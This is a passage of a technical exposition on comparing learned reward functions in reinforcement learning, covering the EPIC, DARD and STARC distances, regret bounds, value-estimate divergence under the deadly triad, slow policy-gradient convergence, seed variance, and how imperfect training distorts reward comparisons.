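Under R_B, the average reward is 5 for leaving room 1, −5 for leaving room 2, and 0 overall. The adjusted reward for crossing from room 1 to room 2 is therefore 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5. The adjusted versions of R_A and R_B are identical, although the original functions look very different.

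The second step is to draw transitions from a coverage distribution and compute the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. The EPIC distance is the Pearson distance

D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for perfect correlation, about 0.71 for none, and 1 for perfect opposition. Correlation ignores scale, so multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the distance.

With uniform coverage, the distance between R_A and R_B is 0. Without the first step it would have been 0.38, although the two rewards have the same optimal policies. The distance between R_A and R_C is 0.71. Starting in room 1, the best policy for R_A crosses once and stays, which earns 10, while the best policy for R_C keeps crossing and earns 5.26 under R_A, a regret of 4.74.

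In a large environment, we estimate the averages and the correlation from samples. Gleave and colleagues drew 32,768 transitions to measure the correlation and another 32,768 pairs of states and actions for the averages. Each transition needs its own averages, so this takes about a billion evaluations of each reward function but only 65,536 steps in the environment. This works well when the reward is a small network and the environment is slow to run.

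Gleave and colleagues also considered two simpler distances. One is based on the correlation between the returns of whole episodes under the two rewards. Shaping subtracts the potential of the starting state from each return, which doesn't change the correlation if every episode starts in the same state. But if the starting state is random, shaping both rewards with a large potential on one starting state makes both returns depend mostly on where the episode began. The returns then become almost perfectly correlated, however much the rewards disagree.

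The other method searches all shaped and rescaled versions of R_A for the one closest to R_B. In a large environment, this means training a network to represent the potential, and training may not find the closest version. The method avoids computing an optimal policy but still requires optimisation, unlike the averaging formula.

### What an EPIC distance implies about regret

Gleave and colleagues prove that for finite environments,

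J_A(π*_A) − J_A(π*_B) ≤ 16K‖R_A‖₂ D / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R_A‖₂ is the root mean square of the reward over the coverage distribution. K describes how well the coverage distribution covers the moves that the two optimal policies make. It can be any number that satisfies

K · cov(s, a, s′) ≥ p_t(s, a, s′)

for every transition, every time step t and both policies, where cov is the probability of the transition under the coverage distribution and p_t is the probability that the policy makes it at step t. If one of the optimal policies makes a certain move with probability 0.5 at step 3 and the coverage distribution gives that move a probability of 0.01, K must be at least 50. If the coverage distribution leaves the move out, no K is large enough and the bound doesn't apply.

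The proof shows where each factor comes from:

1. Rescale the two adjusted rewards so that each has a root mean square of 1. The EPIC distance is then half the root mean square of their difference, so they differ by at most 2D on average over the coverage distribution.
2. At any step, an optimal policy makes each transition at most K times as often as the coverage distribution does. The average difference along its path is therefore at most 2KD per step, which adds up to 2KD/(1 − γ) with discounting.
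3. The policy for R_B can gain from this difference on its own path and also from the difference on the path of the policy for R_A. The regret under the rescaled reward is therefore at most twice as large, 4KD/(1 − γ).
4. To return to the original scale, multiply by the root mean square of the adjusted R_A, which is at most 4‖R_A‖₂.

Uniform coverage guarantees a valid K without any knowledge of the policies. With 32 states and 4 actions, there are 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 combinations of state, action and next state. Each has a coverage probability of 1/4,096, and a transition's probability can't exceed 1, so K = 4,096 is enough for any policy.

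The resulting bound is very loose. With γ = 0.95 and rewards of 1 or −1, it is 16 × 4,096 × 20, or about 1.3 million, times the distance. Returns lie between −20 and 20, so the regret can't exceed 40. The bound improves on that limit only when the distance is below about 0.00003, which requires a correlation above 0.999999998. In the two-room example, K is 8 and the bound on the regret between R_A and R_C is 640, but the true regret is 4.74 and no policy can lose more than 10.

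A looser bound is still valid and implies that regret shrinks to zero as the distance does. But a learned reward will rarely match the intended one this closely, so for realistic distances the theorem with uniform coverage doesn't limit the regret at all.

### How the optimal policies return through K

A better choice of coverage distribution can make K much smaller. Suppose the 32-state environment has a fixed start and no randomness, and the two optimal policies use ten distinct moves in total. Spreading the coverage evenly over these ten moves reduces K from 4,096 to 10. But we need the two optimal policies to know which ten moves to include, which is the reason for the remark about intractability.

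K can equal 1 only if both policies make the same transitions with the same probabilities at every step, in which case the regret is zero and we don't need a bound.

One could instead collect transitions from a policy that acts at random, but this can be far worse than uniform coverage. In the combination lock with 30 positions, a random policy makes the final correct move about once in a billion attempts, while an optimal policy makes it every time, so K is more than a billion. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, which excludes moves that are unlikely or impossible. This is sensible, but deciding which moves are plausible requires some knowledge of the environment.

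The theorem also has a gap. Skalse and colleagues point out that the first step of the proof holds only if the coverage distribution matches the one used for the averages, which draws the state, action and next state independently. Transitions recorded from a real policy don't have this independence, because the next state depends on the state and action.

We can repair the bound with a short argument of our own. Subtracting the mean from an adjusted reward is a form of shaping, so it doesn't affect which policies are optimal. If we subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation σ_A of the adjusted R_A, both measured over the coverage distribution, the first three steps work for any coverage. The regret is then at most 4Kσ_A D/(1 − γ). In the two-room example, this lowers the bound from 640 to 113, though it still contains the factor K.

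Gleave and colleagues extend their theorem to continuous states and actions by assuming that the reward can't change abruptly between similar transitions. A measure of how far the policies' transitions are from the coverage distribution then replaces K, and calculating it also requires the optimal policies.

### DARD: scoring only moves that can happen

The EPIC formula draws S and S′ independently, so it evaluates the reward on many moves that can't happen. In a corridor with 100 positions where the program can only stay or step to a neighbouring position, only 298 of the 10,000 pairs of positions are possible moves, so about 97 per cent of uniformly drawn pairs are impossible.

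Gleave and colleagues did this on purpose, because moves that are impossible in training may become possible in deployment. But a learned reward is reliable only near its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. No training data include such a move, so the learned reward for it is likely to be arbitrary. EPIC includes these arbitrary values in its averages, which distorts the adjusted rewards for ordinary moves too.

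Wulfe and colleagues propose the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, which replaces most of the impossible moves with ones that a transition model predicts:

C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

S′ is now a state that action A may lead to from s, and S″ is one that A may lead to from s′. Shaping still cancels, and the second step is the same Pearson distance as before. In the corridor, the average for leaving position 5 now covers moves to positions 4, 5 and 6 instead of all 100.

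The last term still includes some impossible moves, because S″ follows s′ rather than S′. Suppose the program moves from position 5 to position 6, and the sampled action is "left". Then S′ is 4 and S″ is 5, so the term evaluates the reward for going left from 4 and arriving at 5. This move is impossible, but it is much closer to the training data than a jump across the corridor.

DARD therefore no longer applies to arbitrary environments. Its users need a transition model, which they may have to learn, and they have to assume that transitions will work similarly in deployment. Wulfe and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable in many physical settings. A robot arm, for example, will obey the same mechanics in deployment, although the objects around it may be different. They accept that without information about the transition function, it is justifiable to treat two rewards as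 different if they disagree only on transitions outside the training data.

DARD also works poorly when all nearby moves have similar rewards. Suppose the reward is minus the distance to a goal in metres, and a robot moves at most a millimetre per step. DARD then compares moves that end within two millimetres of each other, so the adjusted rewards are never larger than 0.002. If the learned reward has random errors of 0.01, the DARD distance will mostly reflect those errors. EPIC doesn't have this problem, because it compares positions across the whole room.

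Wulfe and colleagues prove that shaping does not change the DARD distance, but give no bound on regret. Skalse and colleagues note that the last term of DARD's adjusted reward depends on both s and s′ in a way that no potential can reproduce, so the adjusted reward may not rank policies in the same order as the original. They worry that two rewards could have a small DARD distance but a very large regret.

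They also give a counterexample in which three states follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the program does. Two reward functions are zero for every possible move and differ only on impossible ones. All policies are equally good under both, but the DARD distance is above zero if the coverage distribution includes impossible moves. Wulfe and colleagues take their coverage from recorded behaviour. Both adjusted rewards are zero on every recorded move in this cycle, so the missing regret bound is the more serious objection.

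### STARC: canonicalise, normalise, measure

Skalse and colleagues take the environment as given and try to capture exactly what matters in it. STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that all have three steps:

1. Canonicalise. Replace R with a standard version c(R), which is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution.
2. Normalise. Divide c(R) by its length, or leave it alone if it is zero everywhere.
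3. Measure. Compute the distance between the two results.

Members of the family differ in how they do each step. For example, one might measure length as the square root of the sum of squares, and another as the sum of absolute values. Every member gives a distance of zero exactly when the two rewards order policies the same way in the environment. EPIC and DARD remove only shaping, so they can give a positive distance to rewards that order all policies the same way.

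One way to canonicalise is Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL. We choose any policy π and keep it fixed. Let V^π(s) be the expected return under R from following π from state s. Then

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)],

where S′ is the random next state after taking action a in s. This is the amount by which taking action a once, and then following π, does better than following π from the start. Taking the average over S′ removes S′-redistribution. V^π acts as a potential, which removes the shaping.

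In the example with two rooms, let π choose at random between staying and crossing. Under R_B, V^π is 5 for room 1 and −5 for room 2. Crossing from room 1 has a canonical reward of 10 − 5 + 0.9 × (−5) = 0.5, the same as under R_A. The other canonical rewards also match the table above, because a random choice makes both rooms equally likely to come next, as EPIC assumes. If the Euclidean norm is used for both length and distance, the STARC distance between R_A and R_C is 1.41, out of a possible 2.

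### Evaluating a policy instead of finding the best one

VAL needs the returns of a policy, but we choose that policy ourselves. This replaces policy optimisation with policy evaluation, which is a much easier problem. The values of a fixed policy satisfy

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a)[R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′)].

Value iteration has a maximum over actions where this equation has an average. Without the maximum, we have one linear equation per state and can solve them all directly.

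If the environment is too large for that, we can run the policy many times from a state and average the returns. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.95, the standard error after 10,000 runs is at most 0.2, regardless of the number of states. The combination lock shows how different evaluating a policy is from finding an optimal one. A random policy almost never opens the lock, so its expected return is practically zero. If every sampled attempt fails, the estimate is still correct to within about a billionth of the prize, but the sample doesn't help us find the code.

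Skalse and colleagues suggest training a neural network to predict V^π for a fixed π, which gives the values of all states at once. They then estimate the length and the distance from random transitions. They note that STARC distances can be computed exactly in polynomial time for tabular environments.

Evaluation still requires coverage, because STARC compares canonical rewards over all states and actions. The sample has to include the states where the two rewards disagree. If R_A rewards opening the lock and R_B penalizes it, transitions recorded from random attempts will almost certainly not show the difference. A simulator that can start in any state solves this problem, as it does for exploration.

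### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues want a small distance to guarantee low regret, and vice versa. They state both conditions using their wider definition of regret, which covers any change of policy that doesn't lower the return under R_B.

A distance d is sound if there is a positive number U such that, for all reward functions R_A and R_B and all policies π₁ and π₂ with J_B(π₂) ≥ J_B(π₁),

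J_A(π₁) − J_A(π₂) ≤ U · (max J_A − min J_A) · d(R_A, R_B).

The maximum and minimum are over all policies. If the distance is small, switching to a policy with an equal or higher return under R_B can reduce the return under R_A by at most a small fraction of its range.

The distance is complete if there is a positive number L such that, for all R_A and R_B, some pair of policies with J_B(π₂) ≥ J_B(π₁) satisfies

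J_A(π₁) − J_A(π₂) ≥ L · (max J_A − min J_A) · d(R_A, R_B).

If the distance is large, some move is therefore acceptable under R_B but loses a substantial part of the range. The definition also requires a distance of zero when all policies are equally good under both rewards.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is both sound and complete, and that any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors.

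We can represent a policy by the expected discounted number of times it makes each transition. Its expected return is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward for that transition. A reward function is therefore a direction in the space of policies, and optimizing it means moving as far as possible in that direction. STARC removes the parts of each reward that can't affect the ranking of policies, then measures roughly the angle between the two resulting directions. If the angle is small, a policy change that increases return under one reward can't greatly reduce it under the other.

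Even with completeness, two rewards can have a large STARC distance when the regret between their optimal policies is small. In the earlier example with states A, B and C, both rewards lead to A in testing, but they disagree about B and C. The STARC distance is positive because the program could move from B to C. Since the distance doesn't determine the regret between two optimal policies, it can be easy to compute even though the exit-state construction shows that this regret is as hard to compute as the optimal return.

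### What the STARC bound leaves out

The bound limits regret as a fraction of the range of returns. To convert this into an absolute figure, we need the range itself, which requires finding the best and worst policies under R_A, and that is policy optimisation again. We can avoid this by using a crude upper limit on the range, 2R_max/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest absolute value of the reward. But if the actual range is much smaller, the resulting bound on absolute regret will be far too high.

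U also depends on the environment. Suppose a program starts in state x with probability 0.999 and in state y with probability 0.001, chooses once between two actions, and stops. R_A gives the two actions rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 in x, and 1 and −1 in y. R_B is the same, except that it swaps the two rewards in x.

The rewards in y are a thousand times larger than those in x, so the canonical rewards are nearly identical and the STARC distance is 0.002. But the program almost always starts in x, where the wrong action is optimal under R_B. Following the best policy for R_B therefore loses about 0.002, half the range of 0.004, so U must be at least 250 in this environment. If we replace one in a thousand with one in a million throughout, U must be at least 250,000.

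The theorem shows that some U exists for each environment, but not that one value works for all of them. A STARC distance of 0.002 may mean a negligible loss in one environment and a serious one in another. Unless we know U, the distance is more reliable for ranking learned rewards in one environment than for certifying that any of them is safe.

### Should a reward distance depend on the environment?

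Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC to be independent of the transition function because the deployment environment may be unknown. Skalse and colleagues prove that, by their own definition of soundness, EPIC is not sound in any environment.

A program presses either a left or a right button at each step, and a coin then lands heads or tails. Both rewards give 100 for heads and −100 for tails. R_A adds 1 for pressing left and subtracts 1 for pressing right, and R_B does the opposite. The discount factor γ is 0.9. In the first environment, the coin is fair and the buttons don't affect it. In the second, pressing left always produces heads and pressing right always produces tails.

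| Environment | EPIC distance | STARC distance | Regret as a fraction of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.01 | 2 | 1 |
| Buttons control the coin | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

With a fair coin, the program can influence only the bonus of 1, which the two rewards assign in opposite ways. Optimizing R_B earns −10 under R_A instead of 10. EPIC still gives a distance of 0.01, because most of the variation in both rewards comes from the coin. If we replace 100 with 10,000, the distance falls to 0.0001 and the regret is still the entire range. No fixed U covers all such cases, so EPIC is not sound.

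This is consistent with the bound that Gleave and colleagues proved, because it is proportional to ‖R_A‖₂, which is about 100 here. If the coin also decides the starting state, uniform coverage gives K = 2 and the bound is 320, well above the true regret of 20. Skalse and colleagues argue that regret should not be judged against the size of the rewards, because losing 20 out of a possible 20 is disastrous whatever else the reward function contains. This argument is convincing when the environment is known.

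The small EPIC distance makes more sense if we don't know how the buttons affect the coin. When the buttons control the coin, returns range from −1,010 to 1,010, and a loss of 20 would be only about 1 per cent of that range. The program presses left under either reward, so the regret is zero. The STARC distance for the fair coin would be seriously misleading in this case, because it is at its maximum.

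Skalse and colleagues also strengthen the case for EPIC by extending its regret bound. Their version covers any change of policy that doesn't lower expected return under R_B, not just the change between optimal policies, and uses the same constant for every transition function and starting distribution. They acknowledge that distances like EPIC are an option for people who don't want to depend on the transition function, though they consider the guarantee weaker.

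Their main answer is to sample the environment where the reward will be used. In the example, this means pressing the buttons a few times to see what the coin does. If nobody has access to that environment, we could compute the STARC distance for each environment we consider possible and report the largest, which would be 2 in the example, a correct warning about the fair coin. But we would need a list of possible environments, and a separate U for each one to turn the distances into limits on regret.

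EPIC doesn't need such a list, but the usefulness of its guarantee depends on the constants in the bound and the rewards it evaluates. With uniform coverage, the bound holds in every environment but is usually too loose to be useful. The distance also depends on rewards for moves that nobody has observed, where a learned reward may be meaningless. It remains unclear how to tell whether a disagreement on such moves indicates a problem in deployment or is just noise from the learning process.

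## When reinforcement learning diverges or stalls

The rollout method is only as reliable as its training, and Gleave and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may not converge outside trivial environments. One standard method diverges even in a trivial environment with seven states where every reward is zero.

### Estimates that grow without limit

Many algorithms estimate the value of a state, the expected return from it, without waiting for a full return. After each move, they add the reward to γ times the current estimate for the next state, then shift the previous state's estimate towards that sum. Researchers call this bootstrapping because one estimate supplies the target for another.

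In a large environment, a program uses function approximation, meaning it computes its estimates from weights that many states share, as a neural network does. Learning is off-policy if the program estimates one policy's values from data collected by following another.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses an example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) to explain how function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning can together cause divergence. The first of two states leads to the second, where the program stays for a while before the episode ends. All rewards are zero. The program has a single weight, w, and estimates the values of the two states as w and 2w.

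With γ = 0.9 and w = 1, the target for the first state is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Its estimate is only 1, so the update raises w, which also raises the second state's estimate and therefore the next target. If the program updates only the first state, with a step size of 0.1, w grows by 8 per cent each time and reaches about 2,200 after 100 updates. Updates in the second state lower w. A program that learns from its own visits makes many updates in the second state for each visit to the first, so w shrinks to the correct value of zero.

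Baird's example from 1995 has seven states and eight weights, which is enough to represent any set of values exactly. One action always leads to the seventh state, and the other leads to one of the first six at random. We want to estimate the values of the policy that always takes the first action. Since all rewards are zero, the correct values are zero.

The estimate for state i is 2wᵢ + w₈ for each of the first six states, and w₇ + 2w₈ for the seventh. If w₇ starts at 10 and the other weights start at 1, the estimates are 3 and 12. With γ = 0.99, the target for every state is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. The estimate is 8.88 too low in each of the first six states and 0.12 too high in the seventh.

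Suppose we update all seven states equally often, with a step size of 0.01. The weight w₈ has a coefficient of 1 in six estimates and 2 in the seventh, so one sweep changes it by

0.01 × (6 × 8.88 − 2 × 0.12)/7 ≈ 0.076.

The estimate for the seventh state therefore rises to 12.15, although its own error alone would have lowered it slightly. The next target is higher, and the estimate rises again.

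| Sweeps | w₁ to w₆ | w₇ | w₈ | Estimate, first six states | Estimate, seventh state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 10.0 | 1.08 | 3.13 | 12.15 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 17.4 | 29.2 |
| 1,000 | 114 | 6.9 | 335 | 564 | 677 |

The estimates eventually double about every 290 sweeps. A smaller step size only slows this growth. Sampling error isn't the cause, because we used the exact transition probabilities throughout.

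Removing any one of the three ingredients stops the growth. If each state had its own weight, raising the first six estimates would not affect the seventh. If the program used full returns as targets, every target would be zero. If it collected data by following the policy it was evaluating, it would spend nearly all its time in the seventh state, where the errors push the estimate down. The combination is called the deadly triad. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says the instability arises because bootstrapping methods typically do not minimise a fixed objective, since each update also moves the target.

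Even evaluating a fixed policy can diverge, as it does in Baird's example. This matters for the STARC distances because Skalse and colleagues suggest training a network to predict the values of a fixed policy. An experimenter can avoid the deadly triad in that case by collecting the data with that policy or by averaging full returns.

### Exact gradients and exponential time

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. In the softmax version, every action in every state has a score, and the policy takes an action with probability proportional to e raised to its score. The program repeatedly changes the scores in the direction that increases expected return fastest. Earlier researchers had proved that this eventually leads to an optimal policy for environments in table form.

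Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, showed how long "eventually" can be. They constructed tabular environments with at most three actions per state where the method needs at least

(c₁/η) |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

updates to bring the average shortfall from the optimal value down to 0.07. Here η is the step size, c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The program starts by choosing actions uniformly at random, its starting state is equally likely to be any state, and it knows every gradient exactly. More data or better exploration therefore wouldn't help.

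Learning can stall partly because the gradient for an action's score is proportional to the probability of taking that action, so an action that has become very unlikely recovers slowly, even when it is the best one. This happens, for example, in a one-step problem with two actions, where the better action earns a reward 1 higher than the other and the step size is 0.1. The natural policy gradient variant cancels the effect of the probability, so an action's score rises according to how good the action is, however rarely the program takes it.

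| Starting probability of the better action | Updates to reach 0.5, softmax policy gradient | Updates to reach 0.5, natural policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 5,000 | about 70 |
| 0.000001 | about 5 million | about 140 |

In Li and colleagues' environments, delays like this compound along a chain of states. The number of updates a state needs to converge is at least about the 1.5th power of the number needed by the state two places before it. Ignoring constants, if one state needs a million updates, the states two, four and six places later need about a billion, 3 × 10¹³ and 10²⁰.

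The obstacle is the algorithm rather than the problem. With γ = 0.97, value iteration gets within 0.07 of the optimal values in about 200 sweeps. Natural policy gradient is guaranteed to reach the same accuracy in on the order of 1/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, or about 16,000, again ignoring constants. Li and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why PPO and TRPO, two widely used algorithms based on natural policy gradient, do better in practice. Their theorem is still about very large worst cases. It requires the number of states to be at least a constant times (1 − γ)⁻⁶, and (1 − γ)⁻⁶ alone is more than 200 million at γ = 0.96.

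### How often training goes wrong

The proofs don't show whether such failures occur in ordinary use. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this on deep Q-networks, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as combining all three parts of the deadly triad. A deep Q-network predicts the value of each action in a video game. Its target is the reward plus γ times the highest predicted value in the next state, and it learns from stored moves made by its earlier policies.

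"Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad" tested 336 combinations of settings on 57 Atari games, with three training runs of each, about 57,000 in total. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount factor γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. A run counted as "soft divergence" if any value estimate exceeded 100.

No run diverged without limit, but 61 per cent of those using plain Q-learning showed soft divergence. Estimates often passed a million before returning to plausible values. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this pattern in the two-state example by adding a second learnable weight, which made the estimates grow and then converge to zero.

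The rate depended heavily on the settings. These are the figures for plain Q-learning:

| Setting changed | Less soft divergence | More soft divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of real reward before bootstrapping | 10 steps: 21% | 1 step: 94% |
| Size of network | Small: 53% | Larger: 67% |
| Choice of stored moves to learn from | Uniform: 52% | Strongly favouring large errors: 77% |

Bootstrapping from a separate copy of the network, updated only every 10,000 frames, made training much more stable. Double Q-learning, which uses such a copy and also corrects a tendency to overestimate values, diverged about 10 per cent of the time. Larger networks did not diverge less often, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis. They had expected larger networks to behave more like tables, in which this kind of learning does not diverge.

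Runs with impossible estimates usually scored worse, but some reached estimates around 1,000 and still played reasonably well, since a program can choose good actions as long as it ranks them correctly. Plausible estimates don't show that a policy is close to optimal, so an experimenter can use the limit of 100 to detect some failures but not to confirm success.

Better algorithms can remove much of the instability. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) analyses when an update brings estimates closer together and when it drives them apart. The paper uses this analysis to design a version of deep Q-learning that stayed stable on simulated robots without a separate copy of the network, and performed close to or above the best methods of the time. Together with the Atari results, this suggests that unlimited divergence is a minor problem for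 a careful experimenter. Training that stops at a mediocre policy is harder to notice and does more damage to a comparison.

### Seeds, code and cost

Two runs of the same algorithm can give very different policies even when only the random seed differs. The seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, such as a network's starting weights. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average learning curves differed so much that a statistical test indicated they came from different distributions (p = 0.0016).

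Returns also varied between implementations of the same algorithm. With the same network sizes on HalfCheetah, three published versions of TRPO achieved average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. Changing the network could have an even larger effect. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, PPO's average return was 2,790 with two layers of 64 units in its policy network, but only 61 with layers of 400 and 300. Henderson and colleagues note that a larger network may need other settings changed too, so the low return doesn't show that large networks are bad for this task.

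Rescaling a reward doesn't affect its optimal policies, yet in experiments on HalfCheetah, an algorithm called DDPG failed to learn when the reward was multiplied by less than 0.01. The effect varied between environments and depended on how the network normalised its internal signals. Comparing rollouts from the trained policies could therefore show a large difference between R and 0.001R, even though they are the same reward in different units.

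Repeating runs reduces the role of luck, but researchers have often used very few runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured how this affects published conclusions. They ran each algorithm 100 times, training it on all 26 Atari games in a benchmark each time. For one algorithm, the median score from five runs differed from the median of all 100 by 0.03, more than a third of that algorithm's average improvement over a rival. They concluded that reliable medians on this benchmark take about 50 to 100 runs, too many for most research projects.

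We can estimate how many training runs it takes to compare two rewards. Suppose the return varies between runs with a standard deviation of 20, and the policies trained on the two rewards differ by 5 in average return. With n runs for each reward, the standard error of the observed difference is 20√(2/n). Reducing it to 2.5, half the difference we want to detect, takes 128 runs per reward. If the difference were half as large, we would need four times as many.

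Tuning can also bias the comparison. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) compared design choices and settings in more than 250,000 experiments, but on only five simulated robot tasks. The initial distribution of actions mattered a surprising amount, and a paper could easily leave that detail out. An experimenter who tunes the algorithm on R_A and reuses the settings for R_B gives R_A an advantage. Tuning separately for each reward is fairer, but it multiplies the computation needed for tuning by the number of rewards.

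These figures come from studies published between 2017 and 2021, so they are not failure rates for current algorithms. But *Learning to Play* (2026) still warns that deep reinforcement learning can diverge or get stuck in one area of the state space, and *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies variation between runs. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025), which surveys ways to evaluate learned rewards, cautions that a trained policy's performance is sensitive to the training algorithm and to randomness in the environment.

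Failure rates are also hard to carry over from one environment to another. A low failure rate on Atari, for example, may be little help in predicting the failure rate in a warehouse. Conserva and Rauber observe that designers of benchmarks with large state spaces choose the environments from experience, with no guarantee that the selection is diverse enough.

### What imperfect training does to a comparison

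Let π̂_A and π̂_B be the policies that training on R_A and R_B actually produces. An experimenter who cares about R_A observes the gap J_A(π̂_A) − J_A(π̂_B). This is equal to

[J_A(π*_A) − J_A(π*_B)] − [J_A(π*_A) − J_A(π̂_A)] + [J_A(π*_B) − J_A(π̂_B)].

The first bracket is the true regret. The second is the shortfall from training on R_A, and the third is the shortfall from training on R_B, both measured by R_A. The experimenter wants to know the true regret but observes only the total.

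The table gives four possible outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Situation | J_A(π*_A) | J_A(π*_B) | J_A(π̂_A) | J_A(π̂_B) | True regret | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent rewards, poor training on R_B | 100 | 100 | 95 | 60 | 0 | 35 |
| Different rewards, poor training on R_A | 100 | 60 | 55 | 55 | 40 | 0 |
| Different rewards, training on R_B misses its fault | 100 | 60 | 90 | 90 | 40 | 0 |
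| As above, with worse training on R_A | 100 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 40 | −10 |

No policy earns more under R_A than π*_A, so the shortfall from training on R_A is never negative. But π*_B is optimal for a different reward, so the shortfall from training on R_B can be negative. In the third row it is 60 − 90 = −30. The trained policy does better than π*_B under R_A because training stopped before the policy learned the behaviour that R_B wrongly favours. In the fourth row, R_B looks like the better reward to train on, although fully optimising it would lose 40.

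Extra runs give a more precise estimate of the average gap, but they don't remove a shortfall that every run shares. If every run on R_A gets stuck at 55 when the optimum is higher, the average over a thousand runs will still be 55.

The experimenter can catch some errors by evaluating both policies under both rewards. Suppose R_A and R_B are identical up to shaping that leaves returns from the starting state unchanged. In the first row, π̂_A also earns 95 under R_B, while π̂_B, which was trained on R_B, earns only 60. Since π̂_A does better on R_B, training on R_B must have failed. This check takes only a few more evaluations and doesn't require an optimal policy. But it can't reveal a better policy that neither run found, so passing it doesn't show that either policy is optimal.

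### Equivalent rewards that train differently

Potential shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, but it can greatly change training. If the combination lock with 30 positions has a sparse reward of 1 for opening it and 0 otherwise, a program that explores at random will almost never receive the reward.

The potential could be k/30 after k correct moves, and zero once the lock opens or the attempt fails. Without discounting, every correct move then earns 1/30, including the last, which earns the original reward of 1 minus the potential of 29/30. A wrong move after k correct ones earns −k/30 and ends the attempt.

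The total reward for each attempt is the same as before. Opening the lock earns 30 × 1/30 = 1, and an attempt that fails after k correct moves earns k/30 − k/30 = 0. But the program now gets useful feedback at every position. A simple learner that tries both actions at each position and keeps the one with the higher immediate reward opens the lock in at most 31 attempts.

If both programs train for 1,000 attempts, the program with the shaped reward will open the lock, but the program with the sparse reward almost certainly won't. The observed gap in returns is about 1, the full range, even though the true regret is zero.

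Shaping can also make training harder. If we change the sign of the potentials, each correct move except the last earns −1/30, while a wrong move after k correct ones earns k/30. The total rewards are still 1 and 0, so the optimal policy is the same, but a learner that relies on immediate rewards will choose the wrong action.

The most helpful potential assigns each state its optimal value. The shaped reward for the best action is then zero on average, and no other action has a higher average, so the program can choose the best action by considering only one step ahead. But finding this potential requires solving the MDP first.

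Designers often use distance to a goal as a substitute reward. Yu and colleagues describe rewards equal to minus the distance between the current state and the goal, which give feedback at every step where a yes/no reward would be too sparse. Unlike potential shaping, which adds the discounted change in potential, these rewards penalise the program for every step it spends far from the goal. They may therefore favour a different route, such as one that gets close to the goal quickly but takes longer to reach it. If the program learns better with such a reward than with the sparse one, the experimenter still needs to check whether the reward has changed the task.

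### Should the training algorithm be part of the comparison?

Someone who uses rewards to build a working system may reply that nobody will ever run the optimal policy π*_B, and that they care about the policy their own training will produce. On this view, the shortfalls are not measurement errors, because a reward that trains badly is a bad reward for the purpose even if its optimal policy is perfect.

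This changes the quantity we want to measure. Let T(R) be the policy that results from training on R with a particular algorithm, code, settings, budget and environment. To choose between two learned rewards R_B and R_C, we compare the averages of J_A(T(R_B)) and J_A(T(R_C)) over many seeds. Neither average involves an optimal policy. Rewards that differ only by potential shaping or scaling now count as different, because shaping and scaling affect the policy that T produces. Yu and colleagues list training efficiency among the usual measures of a learned reward's quality, which only makes sense if we judge a reward by the results of training on it.

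The reply is right when the comparison copies the procedure people will use, including how they select a policy. If engineers plan to train ten policies and deploy the one that scores highest under R_B, the average over all ten is the wrong figure, because the policy they deploy may also be the one that exploited R_B's faults the most. "The same algorithm" also has to mean the same code, because Henderson and colleagues found differences between versions of TRPO.

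It fails when somebody later optimises the same reward more effectively. For example, a program might start by imitating a person and take a certain harmful action with probability one in a million. The learned reward R_B is wrongly 1 higher for this action than for the usual one, while the intended reward R_A is 1 lower. In this example, the program makes a single choice and is trained with exact gradients and a step size of 0.1, as in the earlier table.

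After 100,000 updates of ordinary softmax policy gradient, the probability of the harmful action is still about one in a million, so the loss under R_A is negligible and R_B passes the test. With natural policy gradient on the same reward and environment, the program takes the harmful action almost every time after 300 updates, and the loss is nearly 1. Ordinary policy gradient was too slow to reveal the fault in R_B, although 100,000 updates might have seemed a more thorough test than 300.

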